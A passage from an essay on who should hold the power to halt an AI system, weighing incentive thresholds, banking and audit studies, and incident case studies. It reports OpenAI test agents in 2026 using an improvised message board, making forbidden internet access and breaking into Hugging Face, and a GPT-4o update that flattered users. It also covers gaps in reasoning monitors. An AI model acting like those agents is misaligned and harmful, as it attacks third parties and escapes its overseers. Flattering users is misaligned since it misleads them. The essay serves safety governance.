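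The halt stays in force during the appeal, because otherwise the head of claims could restart the agent just by objecting. An appeal can suspend a less urgent order, such as one from the insurer's risk group to set a stricter alarm threshold from next month, because little happens in the meantime. US aviation law makes the same distinction. Under the eCFR, an airline can ask the regulator to reconsider an ordered change to its maintenance programme, and the request suspends the order unless an emergency requires immediate action for safety.

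The chief executive has two hours to decide. If he or she doesn't answer, the halt continues and the appeal goes to the chair of the board's risk committee. Two more hours without the agent cost about 1,700 dollars for one policy type, or 17,000 for the whole agent, while two hours of a real fault cost about 333,000. A company whose halts cost far more would need a quicker hearing. NASA lets its research centre directors request one.

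A chief executive who lifts the halt should personally sign to accept the risk, for at most a day. Otherwise the head of claims would be accepting a risk because of someone else's decision. The written record should give the time, the evidence from both sides, the reason for rejecting the risk officer's view, and any conditions. NASA requires an authority that overrules a lower one to explain the decision to the person who raised the issue and to those above them in the chain. The insurer should also send the record to the board's risk committee. With about nine halts a year, the committee has time to read every case and compare each override with what the engineers later found.

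People who want the agent stopped must also be able to appeal. If an engineer believes the fault is real but the risk officer has decided to let the agent run, the agent could pause for half an hour while a second risk officer reviews the evidence. If the second officer also declines to halt the agent, it resumes, and the engineer can appeal to the chief risk officer while it runs.

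## The case for and against placing the stop outside the building team

On the Tuesday of the home-insurance fault, the risk officer stopped part of the agent without asking the engineers' permission. The insurer could have left that decision to the engineers, who had the logs and had already estimated the chance of a fault. The argument for giving it to someone outside the team starts with who is harmed by each kind of mistake.

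### How the threshold moves

Suppose the 20% chance of a fault had applied to the whole agent. Letting it run for the day would cost 0.20 × $4 million = $800,000 on average, while halting it would cost 0.80 × $200,000 = $160,000, so the company should halt it.

Now suppose the engineers decide, and the company judges them by how much of the time the agent runs. They bear the whole cost of a needless halt. Most of the harm from a fault falls on customers and other departments, often months later, so the engineers bear perhaps 5% of it. For them, the expected cost of letting the agent run is 0.20 × 5% × 4 million = 40,000 dollars, and the cost of halting it is 160,000. Even careful, honest engineers would therefore let it run.

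If c is the share of the halt's cost that the decision-maker feels, and h is the share of the harm, the rule for halting becomes

p > cC / (cC + hH)

| Who decides | Share of halt cost felt | Share of harm felt | Halts when the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every loss | 100% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Engineers judged on running time | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| A risk officer blamed only for faults | 5% | 100% | 0.25% |
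| Someone who feels a little of both | 5% | 5% | 4.8% |

When the insurer's alarm goes off, there is an 18% chance of a fault. The engineers would never halt the agent on that alone, but someone who took every loss into account would halt it each time. If each fault would otherwise run for a day, halting at every alarm would save roughly 5 million dollars a year after subtracting the cost of needless halts.

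The 5% is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend on the exact figure. At a 20% chance of a fault, the engineers would still have to feel a fifth of the harm before they chose to halt. The head of claims may have even less reason to halt, because wrongly refused claims lower the department's payouts. If the head of claims feels the harm as a gain at first, no probability of a fault would justify a halt from their point of view.

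A risk officer whom the company blames for faults but never for needless halts has the opposite bias. The chance of a fault on an ordinary day is about 0.5%, twice this officer's threshold, so the officer would halt the agent every day. That would cost about $73 million a year to prevent $7.3 million in losses. If the same officer also decided which risks were acceptable, the agent would hardly ever run. This is a good reason to give the sign-off to the head of claims, who notices when the agent is halted, and to allow appeals against halts.

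The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two shares, so the insurer has a cheaper option than creating a new department. It could pay for halts from a central budget, so that the engineers bear only 5% of that cost too, and their threshold would return to 4.8%. The insurer should probably do this anyway. But a central budget can't cover an engineer's embarrassment at having halted a sound system, and an engineer who changes jobs before a harm appears may bear none of its cost.

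Incentives can also change how likely people think a fault is. In an experiment described in *Incentivizing Calculated Risktaking*, trained commercial bank loan officers with many years of experience rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than when their pay depended on performance. An engineer under pressure to keep the agent running might sincerely put the chance of a fault at 4% when a neutral colleague would say 20%. Even a correct threshold for stopping the agent would not help, because 4% falls below it.

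### People who judge their own projects

Engineers who stop a system they built also have to admit that it has failed. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), participants played a manager dividing investment money between two divisions of a company. Some chose a division to support, learned how it had performed, and then divided a second sum. Others made only the second decision, after someone else had made the first. Participants gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, a pattern now known as *escalation of commitment*.

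Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which people had made the choice and received bad news, and observed no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's money, and the others gave both divisions similar amounts. In 2021, Białek and colleagues reran Staw's experiment with 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. A 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results. Staw's experiment alone is therefore weak support for taking the power to stop the system away from engineers.

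Experiments with real managers are more relevant. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) had senior executives decide whether to withdraw a new product that was failing. The executives were strongly inclined to continue. The researchers then tested five aids meant to reduce this bias, including these four:

| Change of procedure | Effect on the bias | Closest equivalent at the insurer |
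|---|---|---|
| Better information | Little | Better charts for the engineers |
| A stopping rule the manager writes at launch | Little | A trigger that the engineers set for themselves |
| A stopping rule fixed in advance for the manager | Among the two largest reductions | A trigger that the risk group sets |
| A new person who decides whether to stop | Slightly larger still | A risk officer who did not launch the agent |

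None of the aids removed the bias completely. The results suggest that a company cannot solve the problem just by improving its monitoring or asking engineers to write down their own limits. They also suggest that a small company with no risk group could get much of the benefit by having someone outside the team write a trigger.

A losing product mainly costs the company money, whereas a faulty claims agent also harms customers. If customers had been losing money, the executives might have stopped sooner, or they might have been even more reluctant to admit the failure. The experiments also brought in someone who was new to the decision. A risk officer who cleared three similar alerts last month has those decisions to defend, so the insurer should sometimes give the fourth alert to another officer.

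*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested the advice in a working organisation because most earlier research had used students. It found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones.

### A second opinion on mortgages

Banks have long separated the people who sell loans from the people who assess their risk. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) examined 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent, but it paid its risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible when too many borrowers defaulted.

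A computer rated each applicant and calculated the loan as a share of the property's value. Loan officers could approve the safer combinations of rating and loan share on their own, but a risk manager had to decide on the others. In May 2009 the bank began requiring a risk manager's decision for more of these combinations, which let Berg compare similar loans with and without a second opinion. A loan counted as a default if, within two years, the borrower was 90 days late or the bank thought repayment unlikely.

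After the change, the odds of default on the newly covered loans fell by almost 60% relative to the others. A comparison at the new boundary gave a similar result. Among loans for 90% to 100% of the property's value, applicants rated 5 needed only the loan officer's approval, while those rated 6 also needed a risk manager's. Although 6 is the worse rating, 2.5% of borrowers rated 6 defaulted, against 4.4% of those rated 5. The version of Berg's study published in 2015 also reports that the risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half.

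The risk managers achieved this without meeting the borrowers. They all worked in one city, received the documents electronically, and discussed cases with the loan officer by email and phone. Their involvement helped about as much when the loan officer was experienced, so the risk managers' greater experience does not seem to explain the benefit. In a talk about the study, Berg compared the risk managers to the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against making someone a saint. This official knew no more than the others but had different incentives. Candidates rarely failed, because the official's presence was enough to make the others behave properly.

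Some loan officers changed the figures they had entered so that an application would avoid review. Because the bank's system kept the original entries, Berg could correct for this, which lowered one estimate of the effect from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Engineers could avoid the insurer's risk group in the same way, by reclassifying a severe alert as minor. The insurer should keep the first rating of every alert, and the risk group should check a sample of the downgraded alerts.

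Fewer defaults do not prove that the bank gained, since a bank that refuses every loan has no defaults. Berg roughly estimated that the rejected loans would have defaulted at twice the average rate of 5%, or 10% over two years (the working paper prints 15%). At 5% a year, and with the bank expecting to recover about 69% of a defaulted loan, it would have lost about 1.6% of the amount lent each year, compared with a margin of about 1%. The risk managers probably saved the bank money by rejecting these loans, but less than the fall in defaults might suggest.

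The bank also restrained the opposite bias, because its risk managers had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications. They accepted about 80%. A similar quota for halts would be dangerous, because a bad update can cause five real faults in a month. The insurer could instead review each halt afterwards to check whether the evidence available at the time justified it.

Berg's result is good evidence that a second person with different incentives can improve decisions, even when that person knows no more than the first. But it comes from one bank, where the risk managers usually had a day or two to decide before the bank paid out any money, so their work was more like approving a restart than ordering an emergency stop. They could also learn from thousands of similar loans, whereas an AI developer may have seen only a handful of serious incidents.

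### Strong risk departments and weak ones

Comparisons between whole banks give a less consistent picture. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US banking groups that together held 78% of the industry's assets. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength of the risk department from six facts:

- whether the group had a chief risk officer;
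- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than average.

They measured a group's risk by the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Groups that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had falls about 11% smaller in 2007 and 2008. These groups also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with falls 5% to 13% smaller in the following year.

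Banks with powerful risk officers may take fewer risks simply because cautious banks are the ones that hire such officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that suffered most in Russia's 1998 crisis did not strengthen their risk departments more than other banks did afterwards, so the strength of the department may reflect a bank's lasting character. They also compared each bank with itself over time and ran further tests, which suggested that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result. They still say that it is very difficult to separate the effect of a strong risk department from that of a bank's own caution.

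The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a cleaner test by requiring listed banking groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared groups that the law forced to change with groups that already complied, and groups just above each threshold with groups just below it. Risk fell across the industry after the law, but neither the committee nor the officer had a measurable effect near the thresholds. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased risk.

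The two studies are consistent if a risk department's strength matters more than its existence. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, every group they studied had a chief risk officer by 2008, in the middle of the crisis, so having one cannot have been enough to protect a bank. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks treated the requirement as a nuisance, or that the people they appointed were not qualified to catch serious problems.

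Nobody can yet repeat these studies for AI companies, because there is no measure of the danger those companies create equivalent to how far a share price falls on its worst days. The law is still a useful warning that an AI company could appoint a head of safety to satisfy customers or regulators without changing who decides.

### Auditors whom the factories no longer paid

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the factories could look for an auditor who would give them a favorable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than proper measurements would usually cost, so some auditors had probably skipped them.

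The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a randomised trial covering 473 factories. In about half of them, they changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers measured a random 20% of the readings again, without notice.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

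Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from choosing more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The factories with the highest readings made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

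This is the strongest evidence that the person under inspection should not choose or pay the inspector. Gujarat already had other safeguards, but they had not prevented the false readings. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a generous fee and no risk of a second measurement could keep the fee and still accept a bribe. An insurer that gives its risk group a separate budget but never checks the group's work should therefore not expect the full improvement.

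Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries. AI differs in an important way because nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, whereas a second team can usually remeasure a chimney's emissions within a couple of weeks. The insurer can use planted errors to check how accurately its reviewers judge individual claims, but no such check exists for rare disasters. Paying reviewers for accuracy would therefore not work for those risks, although the argument about who chooses and pays the reviewer still holds.

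### When the engineers' knowledge matters more

The case against placing the stop outside the building team is that engineers know far more than a risk officer, and that knowledge can be worth more than neutrality. Suppose the chance of a fault is 20%, and the engineers run a test that detects 90% of real faults and wrongly indicates a fault in 10% of sound systems. A positive result raises the chance of a fault to 69%, and a negative result lowers it to 2.7%. Even engineers who would halt the agent only if the chance of a fault were above 50% will halt it after a positive result and let it run after a negative one, as a neutral person would.

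A weaker test that detects 60% of faults and wrongly flags 20% of sound systems gives a different result. A positive result raises the chance only to 43%, so the engineers let the agent run whatever the test shows. A neutral person would halt it either way. The expected losses per alert are:

| Evidence | Engineers decide | Outsider without the test result | Outsider with the test result |
|---|---|---|---|
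| Strong test | 96,000 dollars | 160,000 dollars | 96,000 dollars |
| Weak test | 800,000 dollars | 160,000 dollars | 160,000 dollars |

The engineers make better decisions than an ignorant outsider when they have the strong test, but do five times worse when they have the weak one. An organisation that can confirm faults quickly could reasonably leave the decision to its engineers. A developer whose model has just done something nobody has seen before usually has only a weak test, and the outsider's neutrality matters most in that case.

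*Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use a mathematical model to show how the two can separate. A boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss finds out, the boss decides. If only the subordinate does, the boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes, since choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore controls the decision in this share of cases:

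(1 − E) × e

If the risk officer can understand the evidence in only 20% of incidents and the engineers can in 90%, the engineers control 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the decisions, although the officer signs all of them. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains control when the superior has too much work and when decisions are urgent, and an officer handling an incident at three in the morning may face both conditions.

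Formal authority can also leave the officer even less informed. In the model, subordinates try less hard to find the answer if the boss is likely to overrule them, and they may also withhold information. Subordinates with a 90% chance of finding their own answer will help the boss only if the boss's choice is worth, on average, more than 90% as much to them as their own. Engineers who expect the officer to halt the agent over their objections therefore have a reason to delay handing over the logs.

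The boss in the basic model defers to the subordinate because the subordinate's proposal never harms the boss. Aghion and Tirole note that when a proposal could be harmful, even an uninformed boss can use formal authority to get information by withholding approval until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the harm. This works only if the boss can verify the evidence. The insurer already has such a rule, since the officer halts the affected claims if no estimate arrives by the deadline. The officer also needs a way to check the estimate, or the engineers could satisfy the rule with any number.

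The model also covers a boss who lets subordinates start without permission but can stop them later at a high cost. Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation". The boss steps in only when the likely loss is large, so subordinates keep more of their initiative than if they needed approval for everything. A power to stop a running system works in much the same way, so it should discourage engineers less than a rule that requires the risk group to approve every change.

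Outsiders also act later. If there is a 20% chance of a fault, halting the whole agent for a day saves $640,000 on average, so each hour of delay loses about $27,000. The insurer can accept an hour's delay to get a neutral decision, but an hour is too long when a developer's AI agent is copying files from another company's network, because the damage may be complete within minutes.

For this reason, engineers on duty should be able to halt a system too. If the stop is placed outside the building team, the team cannot prevent a halt but can still order one. Barrett, Newman and colleagues make a related argument about companies in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley. They advise each organisation to take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information and ability,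 or far more of both than others in the supply chain. Inside a company, the same reasoning supports giving engineers the quick first stop, but not the final decision, because more information does not correct a threshold of 50%.

Review can also become a bottleneck. Suppose three alerts a day reach one risk officer, who needs two hours on average for each and can therefore handle four in an eight-hour day. If alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from arrival to decision is

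1 / (4 − 3) = 1 working day

With 3.5 alerts a day, the average delay doubles to two working days. An overloaded officer may start approving whatever the engineers propose, which puts the engineers back in control. At three alerts a day, a second officer would cut the average delay to a little over two hours. The insurer can also let the officer halt the system first and investigate afterwards, so the queue delays restarts and threshold changes but not emergency stops.

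Finally, engineers may become less careful if they believe catching problems is now someone else's job. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, suggest that this happened at US banks, whose holdings of new and complex financial derivatives rose sharply after they appointed chief risk officers. One proposed reason is that trading-desk managers policed their own risks less. Another is that the new officers favoured these derivatives because they wanted the highest return for a given level of risk. A risk group whose bonus depends on the company's profits could behave the same way. The insurer should therefore keep judging its engineers on how many planted errors their monitors catch, even though the risk group holds the power to stop the system.

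### What independence requires

US bank regulators said in 2026 that the quality of a review does not depend on organisational structure, and the Dodd-Frank results fit that view. A risk group that is separate on the organisation chart may still depend on the engineers for its facts and on the head of claims for its funding. It needs at least five things to make its own decisions.

The risk officer needs access to data that does not pass through the building team. A separate copy of the log helps, but the officer should also be able to run old claims through the agent without asking the engineers. If this lets the officer understand 60% of incidents instead of 20%, the share of incidents that the engineers effectively control falls from 72% to 36%. To protect customers' privacy, the company should record which data the officer opens.

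An outside team with the power to stop the system needs technical staff who can tell when a convincing explanation is wrong. The easiest people to hire are the company's own engineers, who already know the agent. But an engineer who expects to return to the building team next year may hesitate to embarrass future colleagues. The company could require engineers to stay longer on the outside team and bar former members of the building team from reviewing anything they built.

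The risk group needs its own budget, which the board should set. If the head of claims funded the group, an officer who halted the agent in March might see it lose two people in April. Keeping an officer and a deputy on call at all hours would take eight people. At 250,000 dollars each, they would cost 2 million dollars a year, well below the 5 million or so that neutral decisions save the insurer.

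A company with a tenth of the claims would save less, about half a million dollars, but would still need eight people to cover every hour. It would do better to write triggers that its engineers cannot change, let software halt the agent at night, and train a manager from an unrelated department to decide during the day whether to stop it. That manager would understand less than a specialist, but would be new to the decision and have no stake in the agent.

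The group needs *a reporting line to the board*. Its head should be able to speak to the board's risk committee without the chief executive present, and the committee should set that person's pay. Ellul and Yerramilli used pay as a sign of influence, and in 2009 the chief risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only 43.5% of the banking groups they studied. High pay would not help if it depended on how much the agent earned. A fixed salary, like that of Berg's risk managers, avoids this problem.

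Even with direct reporting to the board, its members may lack technical expertise and may find a fluent engineer more persuasive than a cautious risk officer. The committee therefore needs a technical adviser whom management did not choose, at least for disputes about large risks.

Lastly, it needs *protection from dismissal*. The factories in Duflo and colleagues' trial could no longer replace an auditor who gave them a bad report, and a head of claims should not be able to replace a risk officer who orders an unwelcome halt. The same question has come up at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for reasons that the two sides dispute. The insurer could require the board's risk committee to approve any dismissal, demotion or pay cut in the risk group and to record the reasons. Since most halts will prove unnecessary, the committee should not accept an unnecessary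 halt as sufficient reason.

This protection could also shelter an officer who halts everything or never reads the evidence. The committee should be able to remove an officer for poor work, judged by a large number of decisions and by planted alerts, some that justify a halt and some that do not. An officer who halts the agent for nearly all the planted alerts, or clears them all, is not distinguishing between the two kinds.

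## What went wrong where a duty was missing or in the wrong hands

The insurer's losses are invented, but real organisations have also kept systems running after someone saw a warning, or had nobody whose job was to look for one. In the four cases here, AI models under test broke into another company's systems, a chatbot began to flatter its users, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and a space shuttle broke up with seven people on board. These cases show in unusual detail who knew what and when. But they became public because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures do harm, or how many needless halts a stricter division of duties would have caused.

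### OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the preceding weeks, different groups of OpenAI staff had each seen part of the problem. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
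| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | Traced a security alert to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Found signs of an administrator-level break-in to a shared internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Not named | Resumed the hacking tests |
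| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face unnoticed |
| 19–20 July | Incident responders | Followed up a new alert, stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The staff who handled the June alert had worked out that agents in the test were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Yet on 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' messages mattered. Two groups of colleagues had already come across the message board, one of them eight days earlier.

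It is unclear who could have stopped the test in June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, on-call staff determined that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says they advised this, and if it was only advice, somebody else let the test continue. OpenAI also lists the repairs it made before the restart, but not who approved the restart or accepted the remaining risk. By early on 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

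OpenAI wrote in a blog post that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, released the same day, it wrote "could have". In the blog post, OpenAI admitted that staff missed something they ought to have acted on, but in the report it admitted only that they had the chance to act.

No outside review has settled which is right. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. What is known about the earlier warnings, in May and June, comes from OpenAI's own investigation, though the company says that the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers helped validate its key findings.

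An independent risk officer might have stopped the test on 27 June. Stopping it would have delayed a measurement, perhaps by a few days. If a break-in at another company is a hundred times as bad as that delay, halting is justified once the chance of a break-in exceeds about 1%, and the responders already had evidence that agents were moving through the network. They may have found the link to a hacking test reassuring, since hacking is expected in such a test. An officer from outside the team could have made the same mistake, especially without knowing about the May sighting.

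The restart on 7 July was probably a better opportunity. OpenAI had already taken the service offline, so nobody had to argue for a halt. If the tests could not have resumed until a reviewer outside the testing team understood the cause, the reviewer would have had to ask what the agents had been doing with the service, and two groups of colleagues knew part of the answer. The reviewer might still have approved the restart, because the agents went on to use a flaw that OpenAI did not know existed. But knowing the history, the reviewer could have insisted that someone watch the agents closely afterwards.

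OpenAI's account contains no sign that anyone kept the test running to meet a deadline. The case is therefore stronger evidence that warnings need to be passed on than that the teams building a system have the wrong incentives.

Detection was also incomplete, because OpenAI did not run its existing monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for the investigation. The page would also have helped only if the person who received it stopped the test.

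After the incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, the company also paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

OpenAI's organisational changes address the gaps in the record fairly directly. A new protocol is to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it. In August 2026, OpenAI described much of this as work in progress. The company was also building tools to halt a whole category of tests at once, and software to end a test if nobody answers a page. That software would close a gap in OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

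### OpenAI, April 2025

OpenAI knew about doubts about the update when it decided to launch a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, so passing warnings on would not have helped. The update made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision to launch.

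Before each launch, experienced staff spend a long time talking to the new model to judge whether its answers feel right. Some reported that this version felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The other evidence, from OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour and an *A/B test*, generally looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that the company could compare it with the old one. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

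Users' approval in OpenAI's A/B tests was weak evidence about whether the model had become too eager to please. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests use the same kind of rating to compare versions, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well in them.

The testers could raise doubts but could not block the launch. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. The company writes that "we" decided to launch, without naming the person or team that weighed the doubts against the ratings and accepted the risk.

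Once the update was public, OpenAI quickly detected the problem and stopped it. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began returning to the previous version, which worked, and nobody seems to have resisted using it. The return took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

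OpenAI then changed its launch rules to treat behaviour problems, such as false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch. This applies even if the only evidence is an indirect measure or the testers' judgement, and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and planned to try some updates on volunteers first. It did not say who decides whether a tester's doubt is serious enough to block a launch. If the managers who want the launch decide, they can still give the ratings more weight than the tester's doubt.

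Giving each tester a veto would have stopped this update, but it would probably stop many good ones too. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Only a quarter of the updates they doubt are then faulty:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

An independent reviewer who doubts an update could require another week of tests instead of rejecting it. In this case the testers had not yet identified the fault, so it would have been hard to know what to test for. Reading volunteers' conversations would have been more likely to reveal the fault than counting their ratings.

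### Uber's self-driving test car, 2018

Uber's self-driving unit had cameras that could have revealed inattentive operators, but its staff rarely watched the recordings. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but phone records show that she was streaming a television show. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact.

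In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Two further factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood.

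The unit employed more than 1,000 people, including 254 operators in Tempe, but it had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations also had a safety manager's duties. The unit had no formal safety plan and no document setting out who was responsible for assessing risks.

Two earlier decisions had removed safeguards. Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber set these to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

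In autumn 2017, Uber went from two people in each test car to one. The second person had followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber said that a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Anyone with a safety objection would have had to take it to the head of operations, who was also responsible for running the tests.

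Uber's recordings of its operators showed the risk of relying on one person. Uber checked them infrequently, usually after someone had reported a colleague, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had examined recordings of the operator in the crash, who had completed the same test route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

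Regular checks on the Tempe operators would have required roughly one full-time employee, since watching ten minutes of each operator's driving every week would take about 42 hours a week. If an operator used a phone on one shift in five, and ten minutes were enough to notice it, a reviewer would have an 89% chance of catching that operator within ten weeks. Uber could have done this without an independent department, but it needed someone whose job was to do the checks, and the head of operations had many other things to do.

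A safety manager with the power to block changes might also have kept Volvo's automatic braking. In simulations, that braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the speed of impact to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority, so the technical obstacle was not permanent. It's less clear whether a manager in 2017 would have delayed testing to remove it.

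Keeping the second person is a less certain remedy. The NTSB regarded that person as a safeguard, but someone working on a laptop might also have been looking down.

The operator could have stopped the car at any time, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Only Uber's managers or the state could stop the testing programme. Uber did so the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test.

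Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each car again carried two people, and both now had to watch the road. A camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic braking on.

Uber created a separate safety department, led by someone with long experience in safety management, and moved the operational safety and training teams into it from the operations department. This made those teams independent of the ones that develop and test the cars. Employees also gained the right to report a concern and request a suspension of testing, but not the authority to stop testing themselves.

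### The space shuttle Columbia, 2003

Unlike Uber, NASA had safety staff at several levels, but most of them depended on the shuttle programme for funding. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the damaged shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

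Analysts spotted the strike on video of the launch. Their chair, Bob Page, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale to find out whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. Hale pursued the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to a NASA case study (2013).

A team to assess the damage formed the next day. It had more than 30 members, including safety staff (NASA, 2013). Engineers and managers made three requests for images during the flight. The board also counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now.

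The shuttle programme's managers turned down the assessment team's request for images of the wing. They wanted evidence that the wing was in danger, but the team needed the images to provide it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that an organisation that does dangerous work should instead require proof that an operation is safe.

Much of the engineers' concern never reached the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. Engineers at two NASA centres described their worries in e-mails that circulated only among colleagues. The presentation of the damage assessment lasted 40 minutes for other engineers and three minutes for the management team. One slide mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was an estimated 640 times larger than the pieces in the data used to build the damage model. Later analysis put the figure at 400, still far outside the model's tested range.

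The board found that NASA's claim that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem did not reflect reality. Shuttle managers bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the programme paid for the jobs of the safety staff who checked it. One official held four safety roles covering the Johnson Space Center, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

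Outsiders had warned NASA about this arrangement for 17 years. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a government commission called for a safety office independent of NASA's programmes. NASA set one up at headquarters, but in 1990 congressional auditors pointed out that safety staff elsewhere still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2002, a task force reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that such a function hold one of "three keys" needed for a launch, so that it could block any flight.

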